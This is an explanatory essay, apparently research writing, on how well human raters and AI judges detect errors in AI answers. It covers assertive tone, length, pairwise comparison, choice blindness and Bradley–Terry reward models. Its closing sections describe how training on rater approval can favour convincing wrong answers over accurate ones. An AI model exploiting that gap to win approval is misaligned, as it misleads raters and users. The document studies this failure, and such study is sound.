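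Circus creators overestimated their own acts but predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, mainly because managers undervalued unusual acts. Managers did no better than people with no circus background, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016). Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so experience making acts was not enough to make someone a good judge of them.

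Berg thinks that inventing things keeps people open to new ideas, while evaluating them encourages comparison with what worked before. To test this, he randomly assigned people either to think up new products or to write criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, and those who had been inventing were more likely to put the most popular one first. Because the assignment was random, greater talent among the inventors can't explain the result. But the most popular idea was also highly novel, so anything that made people favour novelty would have looked like better judgement. If the most novel idea had been a flop, as some of the unusual acts in the circus study were, the inventors might have done worse.

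Popularity is also an odd standard of correctness, because ordinary viewers can treat their own reaction to an act as a sample of the audience's. This may be why untrained observers could match the managers in Berg's study. Their reactions would not give them the same advantage in judging whether an acrobat's rigging was safe.

### Separating the judge from the maker

Kruger and Dunning limit their claim to fields where skill is mostly knowledge. A basketball coach may understand the game perfectly without being able to dunk, and an art appraiser can judge calligraphy without a hand steady enough to produce it. Finding an argument can similarly take a long search or a flash of insight that checking it does not. Someone may never think to consider both possibilities for Linda, but can see that the argument works when another person lays them out.

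The ability to judge an answer is much harder to separate from the ability to produce one when both require the same knowledge. They often do, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how well doctors assess themselves. Someone who doesn't know a grammatical rule can neither correct a sentence that breaks it nor see that it needs correcting. The only remedies are to teach them the rule, as Kruger and Dunning did with their logic problems, or to give them another way to check.

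Many tasks combine both kinds of skill. Someone who reads English but not Hungarian can tell which of two English translations of a Hungarian novel has livelier dialogue, even if they could never write such dialogue themselves. But they can't tell whether either translator left out a paragraph or misunderstood a joke. A Hungarian reader who knows English but writes it clumsily couldn't produce a good translation either, but they could compare both translations with the original and judge whether they are faithful.

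## Do raters catch the errors in AI answers?

Someone rating AI answers is often in the position of the reader who knows no Hungarian. They can judge the prose but need to do extra work to check its accuracy. To measure how often raters miss errors, researchers compare their verdicts with more trustworthy ones, such as those from an answer key or from specialists who have checked the answers more carefully. The larger experiments of this kind used models released in 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but raters' habits have probably changed much less.

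Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) give a more recent but much smaller example in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three members of their team rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two others rated the same answers, checked them and looked for patterns in what the three had missed. The 23 prompts included everyday problems, such as bus passengers' rights after a delay, and questions about things that don't exist.

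The three evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One of them complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". They also disagreed with one another. When DeepSeek planned a train journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave its plan the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest.

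The evaluators were university researchers who knew the purpose of the study, so they should have been more alert than most raters. But because there were only three of them and the study gives no error rates, it can only suggest what raters pay attention to. Some of the errors are also debatable. When asked about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, Gemini said there was no such charter and then listed other changes UNESCO had made. The analysts considered this misleading, but none of the evaluators objected.

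### Length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length on a larger scale, with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some groups had multiple-choice exam questions and others had trivia, all with known correct answers. Judging by the rates of pay, people spent a minute or less on each question. The trivia groups were not allowed to look anything up.

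The researchers calculated how often people gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one. This is equivalent to the percentage correct in a choice between two items, where guessing gives 50%. They did the same for the probability the model assigned to its own answer being right, which people could not see.

| Answers | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
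| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

A score of 59% or 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 1 for the models. These models were typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews other measurements and finds that models' confidence usually scores between 70% and 85% on factual questions.

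People given exam questions also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how confident their wording was. The shortest only stated an answer, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", without giving reasons. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words long. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

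Length therefore loosened their criterion without measurably changing their sensitivity, but their sensitivity was already close to zero and had little room to fall. This experiment can't show whether a long explanation would make an expert somewhat worse at spotting mistakes, or somewhat better because there is more to check.

People also trusted answers that began "I am sure" much more than those that began "I am not sure", although the researchers had varied the wording without regard to the model's real confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. People still didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which of the others is right.

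A confident AI verdict doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether someone was lying after seeing an AI system's verdict. When the system was very confident that the person was lying, their judgements differed from its verdict by 26 to 40 points on average, depending on the condition. When it was very confident that the person was telling the truth, they differed by only 15 to 23 points. People may be reluctant to accuse someone because of an AI verdict, but that reluctance wouldn't lead them to question a factual error, such as a wrong date in a town's history.

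AI models used to judge answers can also become more lenient when an answer comes with an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 such judges. Plausible explanations made them reject fewer answers, both wrong and correct, by about 11 percentage points on average. Explanations that had the right form but no content specific to the question made the judges slightly stricter, so length alone did not cause the leniency. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed how strict they were, which suggests that leniency towards plausible explanations isn't inevitable. The results don't show how people would respond.

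### Cautious and assertive answers

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study made a single overall judgement of each answer. Raters might do better with a list of errors to look for and permission to check the facts. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave raters both, and also tested whether an answer's style affects the errors people find.

The researchers had five models, including Llama 2, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Most of the requests included a style instruction that was hidden from the raters who saw the answers. One instruction was to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

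One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5. A second group checked the answers for seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. Hosking and colleagues instructed the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the pay rates in their paper imply that a typical rater spent less than three minutes making 14 yes-or-no judgements about errors in each pair of answers, which left little time to look anything up.

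The three researchers carefully labelled 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there were. The last column of the table is the raters' figure divided by the researchers'. This is the largest share of the errors that raters could have caught, because it assumes that every answer they marked as wrong really was wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | According to the raters | Errors caught, at most |
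| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |
| Simple words | 25.0% | 5.1% | 20% |
| Complex words | 18.6% | 4.4% | 24% |

Even without a hidden instruction, raters missed at least about four in five of the answers with factual errors. When the answers were assertive, they missed at least nine in ten. Raters reported errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

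The researchers' figures are based on about 60 answers for each instruction, so the differences between instructions are uncertain. The gap between the researchers' figures and the raters' is too large to be due to chance, except perhaps for the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but the labels would have to be badly wrong to account for the gap.

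We can't tell from these figures whether assertiveness made the raters worse at noticing mistakes (lower sensitivity) or only more lenient (a looser criterion). Hosking and colleagues report how many answers the raters marked as wrong, but not how many of those really were wrong, and either change could have produced the same totals.

Assertiveness also correlated with scores for overall quality, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Good answers may sound more assured anyway, so this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores. The hidden instructions are better evidence, since the researchers chose the style themselves. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest scores, and those written under the assertive one scored slightly higher than ordinary answers. But the cautious instruction changed the content as well as the tone, so some of the difference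 in scores may have been deserved.

Raters preferred longer answers too, up to the point where they became repetitive. Assertiveness and length can therefore both raise an answer's score without making it more accurate, which makes them confounders in human ratings.

### Models that copy a style

A model can learn an assured style much more easily than it can gain knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that people had posted online. According to GPT-4, the share of one model's answers that had an authoritative tone rose from 57% before this training to 98% afterwards, the same as for ChatGPT.

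About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training made the models worse on a separate test of factual questions. One 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong. A reader who doesn't know the field would have trouble choosing between them.

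But the raters judged one set of answers and the factual test measured another, so these results don't show how many errors the raters missed. Many of the 255 prompts may have required little factual knowledge. The imitation models had also become much better at following instructions, and the raters were right to reward that. Without hit and false-alarm rates for the same answers, we can't tell whether the style made raters less sensitive to errors or just more generous.

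The result still shows that preference scores can mislead. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the small models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues say they were surprised at first by how good the models seemed, and found the problem only when they ran tests with known answers.

### Programmers with 20 minutes

Gudibande and colleagues left out programming questions because they thought crowdworkers could not review the answers reliably. People who can program should have an advantage, because they can run the code.

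In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. One answer in each pair was the accepted answer from the website, and the other came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The programmers could run code and search the internet, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT. In 20 minutes, they got through about five questions on average, or roughly two minutes per answer.

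The researchers had already determined which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong by checking them against the accepted answers, official documentation and other sources. The programmers overlooked 39% of the wrong answers. They were most likely to miss errors that took some effort to check, such as by running the code or reading long documentation.

The programmers accepted 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but Kabir and colleagues don't report how often they accepted its correct ones, so we don't know how well they could tell the two apart. Someone who distrusted ChatGPT and rejected 61% of its answers at random would have obtained the same result without detecting any errors. This is plausible because the programmers correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time.

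Programmers in the study preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's in 65% of comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong 77% of the time. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, that figure would have been about 63%. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the gap between 77% and 63% could easily be chance.

Seven of the 12 said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. The researchers didn't vary the style of the explanations, so they could not test whether this was the real reason. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors in it. The study was probably too small to detect any but a very strong link.

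### Easy and hard questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which people could safely supervise a model. They recruited people online, most without special expertise, to judge whether answers were correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. The study covered models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, and the researchers scored the answers automatically against known solutions.

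The researchers used five kinds of task and rated each question's difficulty by people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. Only two tasks had a range of difficulty where people seldom accepted wrong answers. These were addition, but only when the sums were easy, and anagrams, including some fairly difficult ones.

Anagrams are a good example of a computational gap. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg" quickly, but anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can check it letter by letter. Addition has no such shortcut for checking an answer. Another task was to name the most populous city within a certain distance of another city, such as within 27 kilometres of Toronto. A rater who doesn't know the area can't check the answer without a map and population figures.

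As the questions became harder, the models made more mistakes, but people did not reject more answers. This is puzzling because people could recognise which questions were hard. If their sensitivity and criterion had both stayed the same, they would have rejected more answers because more were wrong. At least one must have changed, but the number of rejections doesn't show which.

The newer models in the study also evaded fewer questions than the earlier ones, which had often given replies that were plainly not answers. They gave more correct answers, but also more plausible wrong ones. This makes supervision harder even if people's abilities stay the same, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than a failure to answer.

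### What raters do notice

Raters are much better at spotting failures like these, which they can see without looking anything up. Before varying the style of answers, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten kinds of error. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the raters' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer had refused a reasonable request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

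A separate group scored the overall quality of the same answers. Refusals lowered these scores more than any other error. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request also lowered them, but by much less. Preference scores therefore contain information about accuracy, though a developer who wants accurate answers would probably give accuracy more weight than the raters did.

To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers also included some answers written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so random clicking is unlikely to explain the poor results on factual errors. But raters also marked these answers as less factual, even though an accurate description of the wrong product is still accurate. After noticing one serious fault, they seem to have assumed there were others.

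This tendency could also make raters less inclined to suspect the facts in an answer they like overall. Looking for specific errors first may help. Crowdworkers who checked an answer for errors before scoring it overall gave scores that reflected almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who judged only overall quality. However, the checklist could not correct for errors they missed.

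Specialists can be very consistent when they are looking for a single, well-defined failing. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests how 20 AI models respond when a user's question about an image contains a false assumption. Two experts from the research team read 360 of the responses and decided whether each had corrected the assumption or gone along with it. Their agreement was 0.86 on a similar scale. Two people can agree and both be wrong, but there was little room for error here because the experts knew in advance which assumption was false. The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study had a harder task with the UNESCO charter, because they first had to find out that it didn't exist.

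## Does choosing between two answers help the rater?

Many raters in these experiments scored each answer separately or checked it against a list of errors. In RLHF, raters usually compare two answers instead, which can help them notice a mistake they would otherwise miss. A rater who reads that the Lisbon earthquake struck in 1765 may not question the date. But if the other answer gives 1755, at least one of the dates must be wrong, and the rater knows what to look up.

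### A target next to its own lure

Suppose you study a picture of a horse, and the lure is a picture of a very similar horse. A yes/no test shows you one picture at a time, while a forced-choice test shows you both together.

The similar horse will feel familiar too, but usually slightly less so. The two feelings also tend to rise and fall together. If you looked closely at the first picture, both horses will feel very familiar, and if you barely glanced at it, neither will. In 2003, Norman and O'Reilly used computer models of memory to show why this helps. A forced choice depends only on the difference between the two feelings, so any variation they share cancels out:

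Var(S − L) = Var(S) + Var(L) − 2Cov(S, L)

S is the familiarity of the studied item, and L is the familiarity of the lure. Var is variance, and Cov is covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. A small difference between S and L is more reliable when their covariance is higher.

The usual formula for a choice between two items assumes that the covariance is zero. If the two impressions have a correlation of ρ, it becomes:

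P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − ρ)))

For a rater with a d′ of 0.84, the expected share of correct choices rises from 72% with no correlation to 83% with a correlation of 0.62, which is roughly the level in one of Norman and O'Reilly's simulations.

People also do better with pairs in practice. In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*, Trelle, Henson and colleagues (2017) showed 32 younger and 32 older adults two sets of 200 everyday objects and tested them with both yes/no questions and pairs, using very similar lures. The prediction in the table comes from the groups' average yes/no results and assumes independent impressions.

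| Participants | Studied objects accepted | Similar lures accepted | Predicted correct in pairs | Actually correct in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18–28 | 88% | 39% | 85% | 88% |
| Aged 60–80 | 88% | 54% | 78% | 85% |

An experiment in *Event-related potentials during encoding coincide with subsequent forced-choice mnemonic discrimination* (2024) isolated the effect of which lure is paired with a target. Its 43 participants were more accurate, and about a quarter of a second faster, when a target appeared next to its own lure than next to another target's lure.

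Pairing seems to help familiarity more than recollection. Norman and O'Reilly simulated both, and only the familiarity model benefited. Ellen Migo and colleagues found in 2009 that young adults could do well in a forced choice by relying on familiarity alone, whereas in the yes/no test they mostly had to recall the studied object and notice a mismatch. Patient Y.R., whose brain damage had left her barely able to recall details, did much worse than healthy people on a yes/no test with very similar lures, but slightly better than their average in a forced choice. Some studies of other patients with similar damage found no such benefit, so her case may not be typical. The general pattern is still encouraging for raters, who often have only an overall impression to go on.

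The benefit also depends on being able to see the difference between the options. Trelle and colleagues gave 42 of their older participants a separate test of whether two similar objects matched. Those who did well gained more from the forced choice than those who did badly.

In these memory tests, any difference between the two pictures is a clue to which one is old. But when a rater compares two histories of a town, differences in length and tone stand out as well as differences in dates. Anything the two histories share is harder to notice, including mistakes. If both wrongly date the earthquake to 1765, reading the second may only make the rater more certain of the date.

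### Comparing translations

Raters judging text also seem to benefit from seeing two versions. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators assess machine translations of news articles in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just chose the better of two. The table shows how well they agreed on which translation was better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

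| Languages | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, only choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Showing translations side by side most clearly improved consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both about two-thirds of the time if they saw them side by side, but only about a quarter of the time if they saw them separately. They also marked more accuracy errors in these translations when they saw them side by side, although nobody independently checked that the extra errors were real.

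Simply choosing the better translation, which is closest to what RLHF raters do, improved agreement only slightly. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and that length may sway them. Comparing translations seems to have helped most when it was part of a search for errors.

Comparisons also worked better in smaller studies of other material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions agreed more with one another and with the dataset's reference judgements when they compared captions than when they rated them directly.

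### When the culprit is missing

A rater asked to choose between two wrong answers will still pick a winner. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in police line-ups, where a witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In 1984, Gary Wells proposed that witnesses tend to choose whichever person in the line-up most resembles their memory of the culprit. This works well if the culprit is there, but if not, the witness may choose someone else who is the closest match.

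The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* describes an experiment in which Wells and colleagues staged a crime for 200 witnesses. They warned every witness that the culprit might not be in the line-up and let them choose nobody. For half of the witnesses, they removed the culprit without replacing him.

| Witness's choice | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
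| --- | --- | --- |
| The culprit | 54% | – |
| An innocent person | 25% | 68% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

If everyone who would have picked the culprit had noticed that he was missing, about 75% of the second group would have chosen nobody. Only 32% did, so most of those who would have picked the culprit presumably picked someone else.

Wells and Rod Lindsay recommended showing the faces in a lineup one at a time, so that witnesses would compare each face with their memory and not with the other faces. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) reports that in Wells and Lindsay's first test, this reduced false identifications of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, but also reduced correct identifications from 58% to 50%. Many police forces adopted the method.

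Researchers who use signal detection theory dispute that relative judgement explains Wells's results. Suppose a witness will identify anyone whose resemblance to the culprit scores at least 6 out of 10. The culprit scores 9 and an innocent man scores 7. If the culprit is removed from the lineup, the witness picks the innocent man, because his score is also above 6. Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund showed that a model of this kind could reproduce Wells's results without any relative judgement. John Wixted and Laura Mickes have also argued that witnesses who see one face at a time may feel less pressure to choose, and so set a stricter criterion.

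Wixted and Mickes go further and propose that comparing faces improves sensitivity. If everyone in the line-up has brown hair, a witness who sees them together can tell that hair colour doesn't help and concentrate on features that differ. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020) points out that this theory and Wells's make opposite predictions about which kind of line-up is better. However, Carlson, Jones and colleagues note in *Lineup fairness* (2019) that even a witness with a good memory may struggle if the fillers look too much like the suspect.

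Researchers also dispute whether witnesses who don't clearly recognise anyone are just guessing. McAdoo and Gronlund had students study faces either once or three times, then rank three faces by how likely they were to have seen each one. When students didn't rank the studied face first, they ranked it second 62% of the time if they had seen it three times and 55% if they had seen it once. Guessing would have given 50%. People's second choices therefore contain some information about which face they studied, although every set in this experiment included a studied face.

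Researchers still disagree about how eyewitnesses choose from a line-up. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) reviews several competing models, in which witnesses judge the best match either by its own strength or by how far it stands out from the rest. In most of these models, the witness rejects the line-up if no one exceeds the criterion. A rater who has to choose between two answers cannot reject both, however strict their standards.

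Police also have a safeguard that developers usually lack. In 11 studies of real investigations, witnesses picked a filler in about 24% of line-ups, which was 37% of all the identifications they made. The police knew these were mistakes because they had chosen the fillers themselves. A developer who collects comparisons of new answers generally doesn't know which ones are wrong, and so can't tell when a rater has picked a wrong answer.

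### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, s, and predicts how often one will beat another:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time. A reward model's score, r, is the natural logarithm of this strength, which turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the one that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. In training, each comparison contributes a penalty:

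Loss = −ln P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.31. If it gave that answer only a 27% chance, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same predicted odds as scores of −7 and −8, so the comparisons alone don't establish what score an acceptable answer should have. A wrong answer beating a worse one also counts just as much as a right answer beating a wrong one.

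How often this matters depends on how many pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the other, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is:

P(equally correct) = p² + (1 − p)²

| Chance that each answer is correct | Both correct | Both wrong | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
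| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

If each answer independently has a 50% chance of being correct, half of all pairs are equal in correctness. At 95%, 90.5% are. In those pairs, something other than correctness, such as style, decides the label. The real share is probably higher when both answers come from the same model, because they are likely to share mistakes. But long answers are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so two flawed answers may still differ in correctness, for example if one has two errors and the other has five.

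When both answers are correct, it is fine for style to decide, since the clearer one is better. But as the model improves, the labels contain less evidence about accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, only about 950 of 10,000 comparisons pair a right answer with a wrong one. If raters pick the right answer in 72% of these, 684 labels favour the right answer and 266 favour the wrong one. The other 9,050 comparisons teach the reward model about length, tone and whatever else raters like. If the model is right only 20% of the time, both answers are wrong in nearly two-thirds of pairs, so the label rewards a wrong answer whichever one the rater picks.

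### Swapped choices

People may also be only weakly aware of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

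Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. After some of their choices, they saw a new page with a single answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. Each person was shown the answer they had rejected four times. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

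One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

That case was not typical, as only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 described the answer the person had really chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it even though they didn't report a swap. Another 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer. AI models classified the justifications, and Wu then checked them by hand. Some people may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a technical fault, or not thought it worth mentioning.

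People who miss a swap have a weak grasp of what they chose, but they may still have chosen correctly. A rater can pick the more accurate answer for a good reason and forget a moment later which one it was. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often keep both visible, as Wu acknowledges. In ordinary work, the tool records the choice when the rater makes it, and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. Participants also had little reason to remember which answer they chose if the two were about equally good. Many of the pairs may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance.

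Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges, most of them since superseded. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly but falsely told it that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models gave only their choice at first, four became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 52%. Six models almost never accepted them, whether or not they had given reasons.

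Most of the models gave in when Wu correctly stated their choice but said the other answer was much better and urged them to reconsider. The median rate was 91% across the 13 models with usable results. The comparison with people is loose, because the models could still see both answers and the human participants could not.

### Flipped labels

In a third experiment, Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. But the share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 2.5 percentage points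 with 20% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

Wu regards this as a hidden failure, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of it, because random mistakes make a reward model less confident before they make it wrong. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, A has a lead of two points. Reversing 16% of the labels at random reduces A's win rate to about 76% and its lead to 1.15 points. A is still ahead, so a reward model that learned the new odds perfectly would rank the two answers as before.

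Because real training is imperfect, wrong labels do affect how a reward model scores other answers. With 30% of labels reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and the smaller model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so the model relied more on length when the labels were less informative. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same request, and used a reward model trained on the original labels to score the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice. But the scoring model was trained on the same dataset, so the result does not show that people would have liked the answers less.

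Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But a rater who can't tell two answers apart would be wrong about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group, so the experiment resembles consistent bias more than uncertainty.

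### Changing the question

Raters could be allowed to say that both answers are bad, but this would help only those who already have doubts. A committee report by the line-up researchers Wells, Small and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that police warn witnesses the culprit might not be there. In the experiment with the missing culprit, witnesses had received that warning and could choose nobody, but 68% still picked an innocent person.

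Raters may also differ widely in how often they use such a button. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in about 26% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group, perhaps because they overlooked real differences. Two excellent answers can also tie, so a tie is different from a verdict of "both bad". The basic Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent "both bad", so a developer would have to discard those pairs or use them to train a separate test of whether an answer is acceptable.

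With absolute ratings, people can indicate that an answer isn't good enough, but they use rating scales inconsistently. When annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* scored items from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.65. One gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81%. Using both formats may work better, with a comparison to pick the better answer and a rating to judge whether it is acceptable. Marking errors side by side, as Song and colleagues' translators did, provides both kinds of information but takes longer than choosing an answer.

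Developers can also show raters the same pair again days later, with the answers in the opposite positions. This directly tests whether preferences are stable, which the swapped choices did not. If a rater picks the right answer 72% of the time and makes each mistake independently, they will contradict themselves on about 40% of repeated pairs, and the majority choice from three attempts will be right 81% of the time. But if the mistakes come from a steady preference for polished writing, the rater will make the same choice each time and seem reliable. To find these mistakes, a developer needs pairs in which it already knows whether each answer is right, including some in which both are wrong.

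## What happens when a model is trained to win raters' approval?

Even when a developer knows a rater's rates of hits and false alarms, it can't tell how many of the approved answers are correct, because that also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a share c of the model's answers is correct, and the rater has a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f. Approved correct answers then make up a share ch of everything the model writes, and approved wrong answers a share (1 − c)f, so:

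P(correct, given approval) = ch / (ch + (1 − c)f)

Suppose a rater approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are correct, 80% of the approved answers will be correct. If only 5% of the model's answers are correct, about 17% of the approved answers will be. The table gives the share of approved answers that are correct when the rater approves 80% of correct answers (a hit rate of 80%).

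| Model's answers that are correct | With 20% false alarms | With 50% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 99% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 62% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 5% | 17% | 8% |

The same rater therefore filters answers well on tasks the model usually gets right, but poorly on tasks at the edge of its ability.

Asking the model for new answers until the rater approves one doesn't make the approved answer more likely to be correct. If 5% of answers are correct, each attempt has a 4% chance of producing an approved correct answer and a 19% chance of producing an approved wrong one. The first approval comes after about four attempts on average, and the approved answer still has only a 4/23, or 17%, chance of being correct. A stricter rater who is equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and who approves 60% of correct answers and 7.6% of wrong ones, would raise this to 29%,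 but it would take about ten attempts on average to get an approval.

### The same rater, different errors

Training differs from repeated sampling because training changes the model. Suppose, as a simplification, that in each round the model learns to reproduce the mix of answers that the rater approved in the previous round. If h and f stayed the same, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by h/f, which is 4 in this example. A model that starts at 5% correct, or odds of 1 to 19, would reach odds of 64 to 19 after three rounds, or 77% correct.

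But f is an average over different kinds of wrong answer. Suppose the model starts with 50% correct answers, 40% clumsy errors and 10% convincing errors. The rater approves 80% of the correct answers, 5% of the clumsy errors and 80% of the convincing ones.

| Invented example | Correct | Clumsy errors | Convincing errors | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
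| After one round | 80% | 4% | 16% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 0.3% | 17% | 79% |

The model has improved a great deal, but the same rater's false-alarm rate has almost quadrupled. Further rounds bring almost no improvement.

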